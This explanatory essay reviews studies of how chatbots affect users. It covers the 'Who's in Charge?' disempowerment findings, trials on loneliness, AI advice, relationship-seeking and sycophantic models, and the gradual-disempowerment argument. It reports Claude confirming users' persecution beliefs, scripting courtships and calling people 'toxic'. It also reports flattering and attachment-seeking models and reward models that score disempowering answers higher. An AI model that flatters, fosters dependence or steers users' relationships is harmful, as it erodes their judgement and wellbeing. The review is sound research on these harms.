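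In some conversations Claude confirmed users' elaborate beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others it wrote users' messages for entire courtships and gave them instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying. Some users sent messages Claude had drafted, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

Users nevertheless gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to conversations in general. This doesn't prove that those conversations were good for them, because someone can approve of a love letter when it is drafted and later regret sending it. The ratings matter because developers use such ratings in training. The researchers also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

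Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among those that users submitted as feedback. The researchers do not know why, though the mix of people who gave feedback may have changed. The figures also lack a baseline. Friends encourage grudges and dictate text messages too, and the researchers cannot tell from conversation records whether Claude's users would have got better advice elsewhere.

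### Chatbots and loneliness

Researchers can get the missing comparison from a trial that assigns people to groups at random. The groups should be alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them probably comes from how the researchers treated them.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The trial had nine groups, which combined three ways of talking (typing, speaking to a neutral voice or speaking to a more expressive one) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or whatever the person liked).

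Across the trial, people became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Nobody can tell whether ChatGPT caused either change, because every group used a chatbot. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

People who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. This is only a correlation, because the participants decided how long to talk. For example, a breakup in the second week might have made someone lonelier and also led them to talk to ChatGPT more. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, lists the two questions that the team registered before the trial, which concern the kind of chatbot and the topic of conversation, not the amount of use.

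Fang and colleagues found that people who spoke to ChatGPT were less lonely than those who typed, but the differences were tiny. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, the regression coefficients were −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the expressive one. These figures compare people who spent equal time with the chatbot, but the voices also led people to talk for longer. If longer conversations do harm, the figures leave out part of the effect of adding a voice. The advantages of voice also faded among heavy users.

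Discussing personal topics made people slightly lonelier (a coefficient of 0.03) but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (−0.06, on a scale from 1 to 5) than being free to discuss anything. The ranking of these two kinds of conversation therefore depends on whether the chatbot is judged by loneliness or dependence.

### Does AI advice help the people who follow it?

*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that talking to a chatbot can make people happier in the short term. According to the paper, lasting effects are harder to measure, partly because people tend to return to their usual level of happiness.

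In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute looked for lasting effects of conversations with AI. They had a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. GPT-4o also gave advice to the hobby group, and 59.5% of them said they had followed it. People were no more cautious when the stakes were high, and more than 60% said they had followed the advice even when it had serious consequences or was hard to reverse.

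But the advice did not make them better off than the hobby group. Immediately after the conversation, the change in well-being on a combined scale was 0.09 lower for people who had discussed a problem than for the hobby group. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. People who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but the same was true of advice about hobbies, so people who act on advice may simply be more likely to improve.

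Luettgau and colleagues also looked for harm that the averages might not show. Between 6% and 8% of people in each group developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold or became reliably worse, but the rates were similar whether participants had discussed problems or hobbies. A filter removed potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without it, about 1% of participants would have received at least one, so the trial doesn't establish that unfiltered advice is equally safe.

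The trial found that one conversation about a problem was no better for people than one about a hobby. Because the control group talked about a hobby, the trial doesn't show whether either conversation was better than none, or than talking to a friend. It also relies on people's own reports of whether they followed the advice.

### Chatbots that seek a relationship

People may like a chatbot less over time and still want to keep talking to it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a representative sample of 2,028 UK adults. They talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

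The researchers altered the model's internal calculations to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship. The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user as a friend would, while the most relationship-avoiding version was cold and formal. The table shows how people given relationship-seeking versions differed from those given relationship-avoiding ones.

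| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points, not distinguishable from zero |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations, not distinguishable from zero |

The relationship-seeking versions initially scored 11 points higher for being engaging, but this lead shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session, while sadness at the end of conversations grew. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person develops this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if they also talk about their feelings instead of politics.

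People became most attached to versions with a moderate level of relationship-seeking, and a typical model released in 2025 was already close to that level. A developer who trained a model on people's first impressions would therefore overestimate how much those people would enjoy it a month later.

The topic of conversation mattered too. After a month, people who had discussed emotional subjects with the AI had slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than a group in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once, and the people who had discussed politics were better off than that group. Emotional conversation therefore looks harmful only when compared with political discussion. The comparison with the separate group is weaker evidence because the researchers did not assign people at random between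 the two studies.

### Chatbots that flatter

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to agree with users and flatter them. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that sycophancy makes people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. *Fortune* (2026) reported a concern that sycophantic AI could also lead doctors to settle on their first guess at a diagnosis.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on how sycophantic AI affects people's relationships. The longest lasted three weeks and included 1,364 Americans. Most had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. The rest used no AI in the study.

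People who used the flattering AI became less satisfied with their real social lives than people who used the neutral one, averaging 5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale (0.20 standard deviations lower). If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the flattered group about 56% of the time. The flattered group spent as much time with other people as before, but felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives.

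The trial found evidence of a small effect, under conditions that made it fairly easy to detect. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as refusing to help someone, because flattery is most likely to matter there. Flattering AI was worse than neutral AI. The trial leaves open whether neutral AI is better or worse than none, because the group without AI did not fill in the weekly surveys that measured social satisfaction.

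Flattery did not make people less intellectually humble over the three weeks. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering AI did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more or find it harder to see that person's side. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but these results suggest that flattery does not distort every kind of social judgement.

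When 500 other people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, rather than that it gave the most useful advice. The thumbs-up ratings in *Who's in Charge?* fit the same pattern. A company that gave users the version they preferred could get excellent ratings while making those users slightly less happy with their friends. For this reason, Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that letting users choose an AI's style will be enough to prevent harm.

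They also suspect that an AI that remembers its users could make human company less satisfying, even without flattery. Trials of personalisation have found mixed effects so far. In the UK advice trial, giving GPT-4o personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7% and slightly improved their later well-being. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the AI access to earlier conversations made people see it as slightly more of a friend but had no effect on their emotional or social health.

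*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Google DeepMind that focused on personalisation. For five days, 992 people sought relationship advice from an AI that either knew nothing about them, remembered their earlier sessions, or had a summary of a survey they had filled in. People's sense of closeness to the AI depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Personalisation did change how people shared information and sought advice, and the results differed between remembering sessions and using the survey summary.

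However, the researchers designed the trial to detect differences of 0.30 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as that of flattery on social satisfaction. This matters for any finding of "no effect", because a very small change in each user could still be important if hundreds of millions of people use the same product.

### Effects that trials miss

Trials are poor at finding rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial that gave it to 1,000 people would have about a 90% chance of including no such case. Reports of individual cases, such as those in lawsuits over suicides, may reveal these harms sooner, but they don't show how common the harms are and don't always prove that the AI was responsible.

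The longest of these trials also lasted only four weeks, which is too short to show what happens to a child who grows up with an AI companion. A ten-year trial would be possible in principle, but the model would be long out of date by the end. Predictions about future systems would still depend on assuming that they affect people in ways similar to the tested model.

The trials also did not measure effects on the people around users. Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants how satisfied they were with their friends, but did not ask the friends. In some conversations in *Who's in Charge?*, Claude told users that someone they knew was "toxic" or "narcissistic". If a user then ended the relationship and felt better, a survey of users would record that benefit but miss any harm to the other person.

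Widespread use of AI can affect people in a control group. Suppose 100 people apply for 10 jobs, and researchers give half of them an AI that improves their application letters. The people with the AI get seven of the jobs and the others get three. The trial would show a large benefit, although there are still only 10 jobs. If all 100 applicants used the AI, the average applicant would have the same chance of getting a job as before.

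*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a much larger effect of this kind. *Who's in Charge?* summarises its argument.

1. AI becomes better than people at more and more kinds of work, including the making of culture.
2. Competition pushes people out of important roles in the economy and other social systems.
3. Those systems then depend less on people, who lose some of their ability to keep the systems in line with human values.
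4. People could end up with little influence over their own future.

The combined effect of AI systems might be bad for humanity even if each system obeys its user and could count as friendly when judged alone. A company may replace its staff with AI because its customers want lower prices, and a government may do the same because voters want lower taxes. Each system may leave its user better off. But the company no longer needs its workers' goodwill, and a government that can fund itself by taxing automated firms has less reason to care whether its citizens are content.

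*Who's in Charge?*, which shares two authors with Kulveit's paper, suggests the process could begin before AI works alone. People who use AI assistants may outcompete people who don't. If the assistants distort what those people say and do, important work could drift away from human values while humans still appear to be doing it.

One reply is that people can give up work without giving up power. A driver who relies on satellite navigation may forget how to read a map but still decides where to go, and *Who's in Charge?* does not count this as disempowerment. Similarly, people could own the automated firms and vote on how to share the income. This is a good answer if ownership is widespread and elections still work, but a weaker one for people who own nothing except their ability to work, and for countries where citizens can influence their rulers mainly because the rulers need them.

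AI may also help people keep control. An assistant that reads every proposed law and explains how it would affect its user could make a government easier to hold to account. But each person's assistant would compete with those of companies and officials, who may be able to afford better ones. Whether citizens gained would depend on who had access to which systems, so researchers could not predict it from a trial of one assistant.

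A randomised trial cannot show whether AI reduces people's influence, because there is no second world economy to leave without AI. Trials also cannot test events that could happen only once, such as an AI takeover. Researchers could instead track signs of lost influence, such as a fall in workers' share of income or in how often governments adopt policies that most voters support. A decline in these measures would be hard to interpret because it could have causes other than AI. If AI were the cause, people might have less power to reverse the decline by the time this was clear.
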